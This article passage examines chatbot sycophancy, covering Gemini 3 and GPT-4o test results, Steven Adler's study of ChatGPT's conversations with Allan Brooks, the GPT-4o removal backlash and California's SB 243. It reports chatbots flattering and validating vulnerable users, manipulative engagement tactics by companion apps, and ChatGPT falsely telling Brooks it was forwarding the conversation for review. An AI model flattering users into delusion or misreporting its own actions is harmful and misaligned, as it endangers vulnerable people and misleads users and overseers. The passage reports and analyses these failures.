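When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said the model was less sycophantic. 404 Media describes an outside test in which a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn user who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. PC Gamer reports that Gemini 3 Pro was in the high-risk group with GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did well. A model can improve on its predecessor and still do badly with a vulnerable user. All of these models are now out of date, but the newer models in *FIGS* were still often sycophantic.

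Companies can also monitor for drift after a release. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Steven Adler (2025), a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the conversations of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT convinced over nearly a month that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. The conversations took place in May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering update, so restoring the earlier version had not been enough. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, its reply falsely stated that it was sending the conversation to OpenAI for review. Running such tools on live conversations could catch cases like this within days, but it would reduce privacy somewhat and produce some false alarms.

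### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

The demand for GPT-4o's return is the clearest sign that a company can upset users by making its chatbot less validating. OpenAI gave paying users the old model back within days of replacing it. A week after launching GPT-5, the company also made the new model warmer, with small touches such as "Good question", and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

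Few people still used GPT-4o by then, so the protests against its removal do not show that most users wanted flattery. Many of its remaining users were accustomed to its voice and might have objected to any replacement. They also lost its warmth and its validation together, so we cannot tell from their reaction which they missed. If OpenAI's tests were right, its warmer GPT-5 is some evidence that a company can restore part of the warmth without the sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues' experiment with friendly replies also suggested this.

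### What California requires of companion apps

Companion apps have more to lose from such changes because they sell closeness. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, sets some rules for them. An operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. It must also have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, and it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue.

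An early draft of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that clause before the bill passed. The law therefore does not stop a company from training a companion on message counts, or require it to test whether the companion pleads with users who try to leave. The three-hour reminder would come too late for most of the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues recorded, which worked within minutes.
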